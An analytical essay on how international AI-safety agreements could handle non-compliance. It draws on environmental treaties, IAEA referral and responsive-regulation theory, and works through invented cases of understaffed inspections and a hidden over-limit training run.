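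On 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face began, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second, more specific set of questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

The companies had been sending incident reports, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned about some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

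The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they become aware of it. As in the Medicare case, that could be weeks after the intrusion.

The AI Office doesn't have to depend entirely on the companies, however. Mätzler notes that it has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for businesses that build products on other companies' models. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a dangerous model, a role similar to that of Kyoto's expert review teams. The panel is still new and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

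It's unclear whether the power to fine made companies more cooperative. Virkkunen told DN that all the companies had answered the questions about safety. By contrast, 28 governments ignored the Paris committee for about a year. The companies' response was good, but those asked about safety were probably among the largest. Most of the largest companies had signed the code, and all of them want to keep selling in Europe. The 30 or more companies that had avoided the informal talks would be a fairer test, but the Commission hasn't said how fully they replied.

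The AI Office's powers have so far got the companies to answer its questions. Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission hadn't found a breach or imposed a sanction, and in November Virkkunen still called a formal investigation only a possible next step. It is too early to tell whether fines will make the companies' testing safer. The AI Office has moved from informal talks to letters to pointed questions in about three months, which is quick compared with the environmental committees.

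### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

The United States has chosen a gentler approach, a voluntary accord on internal controls that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

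An auditor who works inside a company could find a weak safeguard before it causes an incident, which neither the OECD nor the Seoul commitments can do. But if only the board sees the findings, the public and other governments won't know whether the company fixed the problem. The accord also gives the government no new penalty for a company that ignores its auditor.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, and a regular dialogue. Axios reported the announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and said a further exchange was due by November. The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

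As far as is publicly known, neither government has promised to report any particular kind of incident or to limit its own development. Neither side has made a commitment it could violate yet, so they don't need a compliance procedure. The channel could still be useful if an American AI agent entered a Chinese system by accident, because the US government could explain what had happened before China assumed it was an attack.

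### Proposals that borrow from environmental treaties

Several researchers have proposed treaties that would go much further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and adds another.

Some proposals copy the structure of environmental law. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework convention, in which governments first agree on broad aims and institutions and then add detailed duties in later protocols. The UN climate convention works this way, and the Kyoto Protocol is one of its protocols. Villalobos and Maas prefer this to a series of separate treaties, which might overlap or contradict each other. A framework convention would also let governments make firm promises where they agree and vaguer ones where the science is uncertain.

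A framework can remain vague for a long time, though, so Villalobos and Maas want the first treaty to list the protocols that should follow and set dates for negotiating them. They also want it to specify how to verify and implement the commitments, and to create an institution for that purpose.

Kyoto's experience supports this advice. Its parties agreed on the compliance rules years after the emission limits, and the rules had a weak legal basis. By the time governments negotiate a procedure separately, they know which of them are likely to be subject to it.

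A group at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has also proposed a framework convention, with nine possible protocols. The convention would prohibit AI development that poses an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safeguards exist. Someone would have to judge when a project posed such a risk, which is more than the Paris committee can do under its rules.

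As Scholefield and colleagues describe them, both proposals borrow the layered structure of environmental treaties more than their compliance committees. Both focus more on persuading states to join than on how to respond when a member fails to comply. Villalobos and Maas, for example, suggest rewarding states that join with access to markets and a share in AI's benefits.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. National AI safety institutes would evaluate these models during development, and accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to make sure development paused.

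Suppose the American institute decided that an American company's model was too dangerous, but the US government let training continue. The treaty makes governments responsible for enforcing the pause and provides for inspections, but it includes no committee to ask the government for an explanation and no agreed response if the explanation was poor. The same gap would affect a well-meaning country whose institute lacked the staff to evaluate a model. For such countries, Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes, which could provide technical help much as UN agencies do under the Montreal Protocol.

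The choice of threshold would strongly affect what kinds of cases arose. The proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would perform 10²¹ operations in about 29 days, and 10,000 such chips would perform 10²⁵ in the same time. With the lower threshold, a university department could break the rules without realising it, and many cases would be honest mistakes that advice could resolve. Nearly all cases under the higher threshold would involve a few wealthy developers that had little need for advice.

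Training methods improve, so a fixed threshold would gradually allow more capable models. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and some researchers want a review every few months. Parties to the ozone treaty are used to revising their controls, but lowering an AI threshold might make a company's training run illegal partway through.

Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising ways to put pressure on governments. They describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries that meet AI safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This restriction closely resembles Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, and it would work best if both the United States and China took part, since few countries could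 withstand losing access to both markets.

Other researchers in the review doubt that governments will agree on any treaty soon. They would build on existing institutions and voluntary standards, and they point out that climate policy also relies on many overlapping bodies. This approach is more realistic in the short term, but the Seoul commitments show how easily a promise can go without follow-up when no institution is responsible for it.

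The drafts that would halt advanced training take arms control as their model instead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above a computing limit and have governments negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues would stop dangerous research as well as large training runs, while keeping today's safe applications available. They believe building a superintelligent system too early could lead to human extinction. If rivals that distrust each other face such a danger, a committee can't wait for a government to report its own violation or give it several years to return to compliance. Their proposal demands far more than the environmental treaties do, and they acknowledge the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

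## Which AI obligations could be handled this way, and what must stand behind the help?

A treaty that limits AI training would also contain duties that have little to do with secret projects, such as filing a yearly list of computing sites or running a testing institute. Negotiators don't have to handle all these duties the same way.

### Four designs

Under the Paris Agreement, the committee can only help, which works best when a government wants help and asks for it. The UN convention on shared rivers and lakes makes asking easier. A government can ask the convention's committee for advice on a difficulty, and under its rules the request doesn't count as an allegation of non-compliance. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* describes a wider trend towards gentle procedures. The Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals left out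 suspension, and the parties to the Aarhus Convention, on public access to environmental information, had issued only one caution by 2019.

The Montreal Protocol starts with help, but its parties can move on to warnings and suspension. The Kyoto Protocol sorted cases by the type of obligation, so a country with faulty emissions accounts faced a fixed consequence even if it was willing to cooperate.

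The last design, direct referral to a political body, comes from arms control. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. If the inspectors find non-compliance, they report it to the agency's head, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. The board must report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and the rules don't require the board to offer help first.

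Referral isn't always quick, though. In November 2003 the agency's head reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. The board didn't find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than three years after the report.

### The theory behind escalation

The best-known argument for offering help first and keeping penalties in reserve comes from domestic regulation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argued that it is a mistake for regulators to always punish or always persuade, because the people they regulate have mixed motives.

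Braithwaite and his colleagues had watched inspections of nursing homes in Australia and the United States. Some managers cared mainly about money, but others agreed to expensive improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. If an inspector treats conscientious managers as crooks, they resent it and make less effort, but if the inspector only persuades, the greedy ones take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended "tit for tat", which means cooperating first, punishing a firm that exploits this, and forgiving it when it starts to comply.

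They arranged the possible responses as a pyramid. In their example, persuasion is at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. They expected most cases to end near the base, because firms would know that harsher penalties would follow.

A regulator also needs the steps in between. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, it can't use that power against a minor offence, and the station knows this. A treaty whose only penalty was expulsion would have the same problem.

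Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 percent was credible. If he was right, up to 80 percent of firms could disobey a regulator without credible penalties, although only 5 percent set out to cheat.

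Under the theory, the regulator can also persuade an incompetent firm to accept expert advice. If an offence is too profitable to deter, the regulator takes away the firm's means of committing it, for example by withdrawing its licence. For AI, that would mean taking away chips.

Persuasion fails, however, when a regulator will deal with a profit-seeking offender only once, because the offender has no future relationship to protect. A government that expected one secret training run to give it a decisive lead would be in much the same position.

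### Does it work?

The evidence for responsive regulation is mixed. The blog post *Responsive regulation (4)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) summarises its author's systematic review of 24 examples. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on factors such as how individual officials applied it. Half of the favourable results were not quantified.

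The review also found that escalation can backfire when officials become too formal. Where the rule of law is weak, the regulator may need to "go hard, go early", because firms may assume a friendly regulator is feeble.

Regulators don't always practise responsive regulation either. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations. They found little tit for tat. Where it did occur, they found slight evidence that it changed firms' behaviour but not their attitudes.

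*What works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Among single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and the results weren't consistent. Combinations of approaches also had a significant effect, but *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) points out that this leaves open how to combine punishment with persuasion. The evidence therefore supports having both available more than using them in a particular order.

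All of this research concerns firms, which answer to governments with police and courts, and a treaty committee has neither. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on Cold War thinking about deterrence for the idea of gradual escalation, but that doesn't prove it works between states.

Cost is another obstacle. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, warned that the harshest sanctions, at the top of the enforcement pyramid, are expensive. Treaty committees usually have little money, so an AI committee would do better with consequences that other governments can impose cheaply, such as refusing an export licence.

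### Sorting the obligations

The right design depends on whether others would notice a state's shortfall, whether the state can correct it, and what the state gains while it lasts. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Type | Shortfall | Would others notice? | Can the state put it right? | Gain to the state | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Yearly list of computing sites is late | Yes, if every party owes a list | Yes | Small | Help first, then escalation |
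| Reporting duty | A site is missing from the list | Only with outside evidence | Yes, unless it hides a breach | Small, or very large if it hides a breach | Quick inspection, then a decision on the track |
| Process duty | The testing institute or licensing office lacks staff | Usually, from budgets and staff numbers | Yes | Some money saved | Help first, then escalation |
| Process duty | A company releases an untested model | The release, yes; poor testing, often not | Not once others have copied it | Some months' lead for the company | Fixed consequence, with the release on hold |
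| Process duty | Model weights are poorly secured | Rarely before a theft | Only before a theft | Money and time saved | Help at once, with a short deadline |
| Hard limit | A training run exceeds the limit | Not reliably | The run can stop, but the knowledge remains | Possibly very large | Immediate stop and direct referral |

Help alone is not enough for any row in the table. A government that asks for advice before it misses a deadline should get it without conditions. But the Paris committee's experience with unresponsive governments suggests that once a deadline has passed, letters need to be backed by some consequence, even if it is only a minor inconvenience.

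Process duties are the hardest to sort because experts can disagree about whether a state has met them. In the research that Scholefield and colleagues review, small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's results considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute says that testing can't yet certify a model as safe. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well isn't necessarily dangerous. A committee could easily check that a test took place, but deciding whether it was good enough might require a ruling, as Croatia's dispute with its Kyoto reviewers did.

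The evidence may also come from the state under review. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a national institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. In a disputed case, the committee should therefore be able to send experts from another institute to observe the tests.

Kyoto's separate tracks are the best overall framework for this mixture of duties, with two changes. Kyoto's enforcement branch kept almost every case, so the facilitative branch had few chances to help. An AI committee should be able to send help while a consequence is in force. It should also be able to move a case to another track when the evidence changes, because a site missing from a report can turn out to be a clerical error or a secret project.

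### An invented case: too few inspectors

Country A has 40 computing sites large enough to declare, and its government must check each one before declaring it. It has three inspectors, who can each check four sites a year. By the deadline of 31 March 2030, it has declared only 12. It reports itself and explains that the other 28 are waiting for a check. Checking them with three inspectors would take another two years and four months.

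The committee and the government agree on this plan of action:

| Deadline | What Country A must do | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2030 | Send a provisional list of all 40 sites, with their owners, power supply and number of chips | None, since permits and electricity records contain most of this |
| 30 June 2030 | Finish checking 15 sites and hire four trainee inspectors | A treaty fund pays for their training |
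| 30 September 2030 | Finish checking 22 sites | Other parties lend four inspectors from 1 July |
| 31 December 2030 | Finish checking 29 sites | The four inspectors stay |
| 31 March 2031 | Finish checking all 40 sites, with the trainees working as inspectors from January | The four inspectors leave after this date |

Country A's own inspectors check three sites in the first quarter. The borrowed inspectors raise that to seven a quarter, and the newly trained ones raise it to 11 in the last quarter. The work takes 12 months instead of 28, and the country ends up with seven inspectors of its own.

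If Country A misses a deadline, exporting countries stop shipping advanced chips the next day to any of its sites that haven't been checked. They don't need to vote first. The ban covers fewer sites as the checks proceed and ends when Country A has done what the deadline required. Under a comparable rule in CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, parties can halt trade in protected species with a country that fails to send annual reports for three years in a row without a good reason.

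If the borrowed inspectors arrive late, the later deadlines move back by the same number of days. North Korea's ozone plan had no such clause. The April deadline doesn't move, because Country A can write a provisional list without help.

The plan also has to allow for the possibility that Country A is hiding something at the unchecked sites. Suppose it has given false information about two of the 28. If the committee's own inspectors visit four chosen at random, they have about a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. With ten visits, the chance rises to about 60 percent. The inspectors would do better to start with the sites that use the most electricity.

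### An invented case: a hidden training run

Country B has left a building with 30,000 H100 chips off its list. Its intelligence service uses the chips to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, above the agreed limit. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, the run takes about 97 days and draws about 42 megawatts. On day 30, an engineer tells the treaty's inspectors about it, and a thermal image confirms that the building is in use.

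If the committee can only offer help, it writes to ask why the site is missing. Country B apologises for a clerical error and declares the building as a weather-forecasting centre. Under rules like the Paris Agreement's, the committee can't examine whether the declaration is true, so it closes the case and records it as a success.

Under the Montreal timetable, Country B has three months to reply, which takes the case to day 120. By then the run has been over for more than three weeks. A later ban on chip sales could still make it harder to use the model widely if Country B buys its chips abroad.

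Kyoto's fast track takes about 14 weeks, so a final decision comes around day 128, which is also too late to stop the run. A fixed penalty might have deterred Country B beforehand, but only if Country B valued what it stood to lose more than the model.

Direct referral has the best chance of stopping the run. The chief inspector informs a council of governments within a day, and the council demands that Country B stop the machines and admit inspectors. If the council acts within a week, 60 days of training remain. The referral fails if Country B can veto the demand, has enough allies on the council, or persuades its members that the engineer is lying. Even if it fails, other governments know about the run while there is still time to prepare.

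The treaty could reduce its dependence on a vote by requiring the machines to stop as soon as the chief inspector presents two independent pieces of evidence. The council would need a majority to let the machines restart, so obstruction would no longer help Country B. If the inspectors confirm the breach, Country B should have to hand over or destroy the model and give up the chips.

### Telling incapacity from bad faith

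Countries A and B both had sites missing from their lists. A committee can't tell why from the omission alone, but it can look at what each government does next.

An overstretched government usually does the parts it can do alone, such as sending a provisional list. It accepts experts when other countries offer them, and some of its mistakes help it while others hurt it. A government that is hiding something may still answer letters promptly, because that is easy to do, but it is more likely to resist visits, and its mistakes tend to be in its favour.

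No single sign is enough to establish whether an omission was deliberate. Suppose, for illustration, that one omission in ten is deliberate. When inspectors ask to visit, 20 percent of honest governments refuse, perhaps to protect military secrets, and so do 90 percent of dishonest ones. Among 100 omissions, 18 honest governments and nine dishonest ones would refuse, so a government that refuses is still twice as likely to be honest as dishonest.

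If the government also turns down free outside experts, which 10 percent of honest governments and 70 percent of dishonest ones would do, the probability of bad faith rises to about 78 percent. That calculation treats the two refusals as independent. A secretive but innocent government might well refuse both, so the true probability would be lower.

A committee shouldn't have to prove intent before it moves a case out of the help track. Any one of three facts could be enough: the government refuses an inspection, somebody has altered the site's logs, or independent evidence contradicts the declaration. The reasons would matter later, when the committee decides how soon to restore the country's rights.

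Different people should make these decisions. Inspectors should establish the facts. A small panel of legal and technical experts should then choose the track. Its members should serve as individuals, as they did under Kyoto, and any member from the country under review should stand aside. Governments should decide only on penalties that go beyond the automatic ones. This division fits Handl's 1997 advice that findings of fact should be strict and responses flexible.

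Experts who deal with the same officials for years can become too close to them. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a role in regulation to guard against this. The Aarhus Convention already lets any member of the public bring a case to its committee, and an AI agreement could give engineers the same right. But the agreement would need staff to sort the complaints. Regulatory Frontlines warns that outsiders tend to notice visible, low-risk violations, and these can crowd out the hidden, dangerous ones.

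### Could a cheater use the helpful phase to gain time?

Country B could imitate Country A by reporting itself for some minor failing, welcoming a team of advisers and negotiating over every deadline while the secret run continued. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss this problem, citing a model in which firms delay compliance because they expect to negotiate a cheaper deal later. They propose to deter delay with penalties and inspections that increase while the talks go on.

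For a suspected breach of a hard limit, it is better to stop the disputed machines on the first day and offer help afterwards, so that a cheater gains nothing at that site by delaying.

Stopping the machines can hurt innocent operators. If 30,000 chips earn $2 an hour each, a 20-day stop would cost the operator about $29 million. The agreement would need a way to compensate an operator after a false alarm, or inspectors would hesitate to order a stop. A stop also wouldn't help against a second site that nobody had found. A government could give up one site to draw attention away from another, so inspectors would have to keep searching elsewhere while the first case was open.

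### Would penalties keep states out?

Governments have recently preferred treaties without penalties, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before the protocol's enforcement branch could rule on Canadian emissions. An AI agreement that punished violations with automatic chip bans might therefore attract few members.

CITES parties can suspend trade with one another, yet the treaty has more than 180 parties, and every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. In both treaties the penalties are narrow, and a country can end them by complying. Ayres and Braithwaite likewise favour a short, painful punishment that ends sooner if the offender cooperates. Greece regained its access to carbon trading in less than seven months. Governments are more likely to accept a penalty like that than an open-ended one, particularly if joining an AI agreement also gives them easier access to chips.

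Negotiators could also let countries join in stages, first accepting the reporting duties, with mild consequences for breaching them, and later the hard limits. This would bring in poorer countries that mainly need inspectors and training.

The objection still mostly holds for the hard limits. CITES and the Montreal Protocol require governments to give up much less than a possible lead in AI, so their wide membership shows only that penalties don't always deter states from joining. A government that wants to keep the option of a very large training run might never move past the reporting stage. Removing the penalties would bring that government into the agreement without restraining it, which is worse than leaving it outside if other governments relax because it has signed.

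### Can anyone compel the United States or China?

No committee can force either country to do anything it has firmly decided against. Both also have a veto in the Security Council, so an AI agreement that copied the IAEA's practice of referring cases there would fail against the two states that matter most. Cases would have to go to the agreement's own council instead, where neither country had a veto.

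Other countries have some power over them. Braithwaite, in *responsive regulation*, describes "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator that can't escalate alone brings in others to add pressure. The idea was meant for poor countries that struggle to regulate powerful corporations. For AI, those others could include the Netherlands, the only source of the machines that print the most advanced chips; Taiwan, where most of those chips come from; and South Korea, which makes much of their memory.

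This network is weaker than it looks. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security and is very unlikely to cut off American companies. China is already under export controls, so further restrictions would hurt it less than they would hurt a country with free access.

The most credible pressure on each country comes from the other. Responding to a breach by also abandoning the limit makes more sense here than it did under the ozone treaty, because if one country secretly exceeded the limit, the other could resume training and reduce the cheater's lead. But both countries would then be racing again, with the dangers the agreement was meant to avoid.

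They would therefore need milder steps before that one. After a small breach, the other side could demand extra inspections. After a larger one, it could halt joint safety research, then stop chip-related trade, and only then train a model of the same size. Ayres and Braithwaite compare a regulator with only one drastic sanction to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces, since neither can credibly respond to a minor provocation.

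Sabotage or an attack on a data centre shouldn't be at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite (2014) qualified his own theory in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, warning that violence at the top can be counterproductive. Between two nuclear powers, such an attack could also start a war.

A committee could still help the United States and China. If American intelligence found an undeclared Chinese site, inspectors whom both governments trusted could establish within days whether it was a breach or a mistake. That could keep a mistake from ending the agreement, and it would make a measured response to a real breach easier to justify. The committee wouldn't stop a government that had decided a lead in AI was worth more than the agreement.
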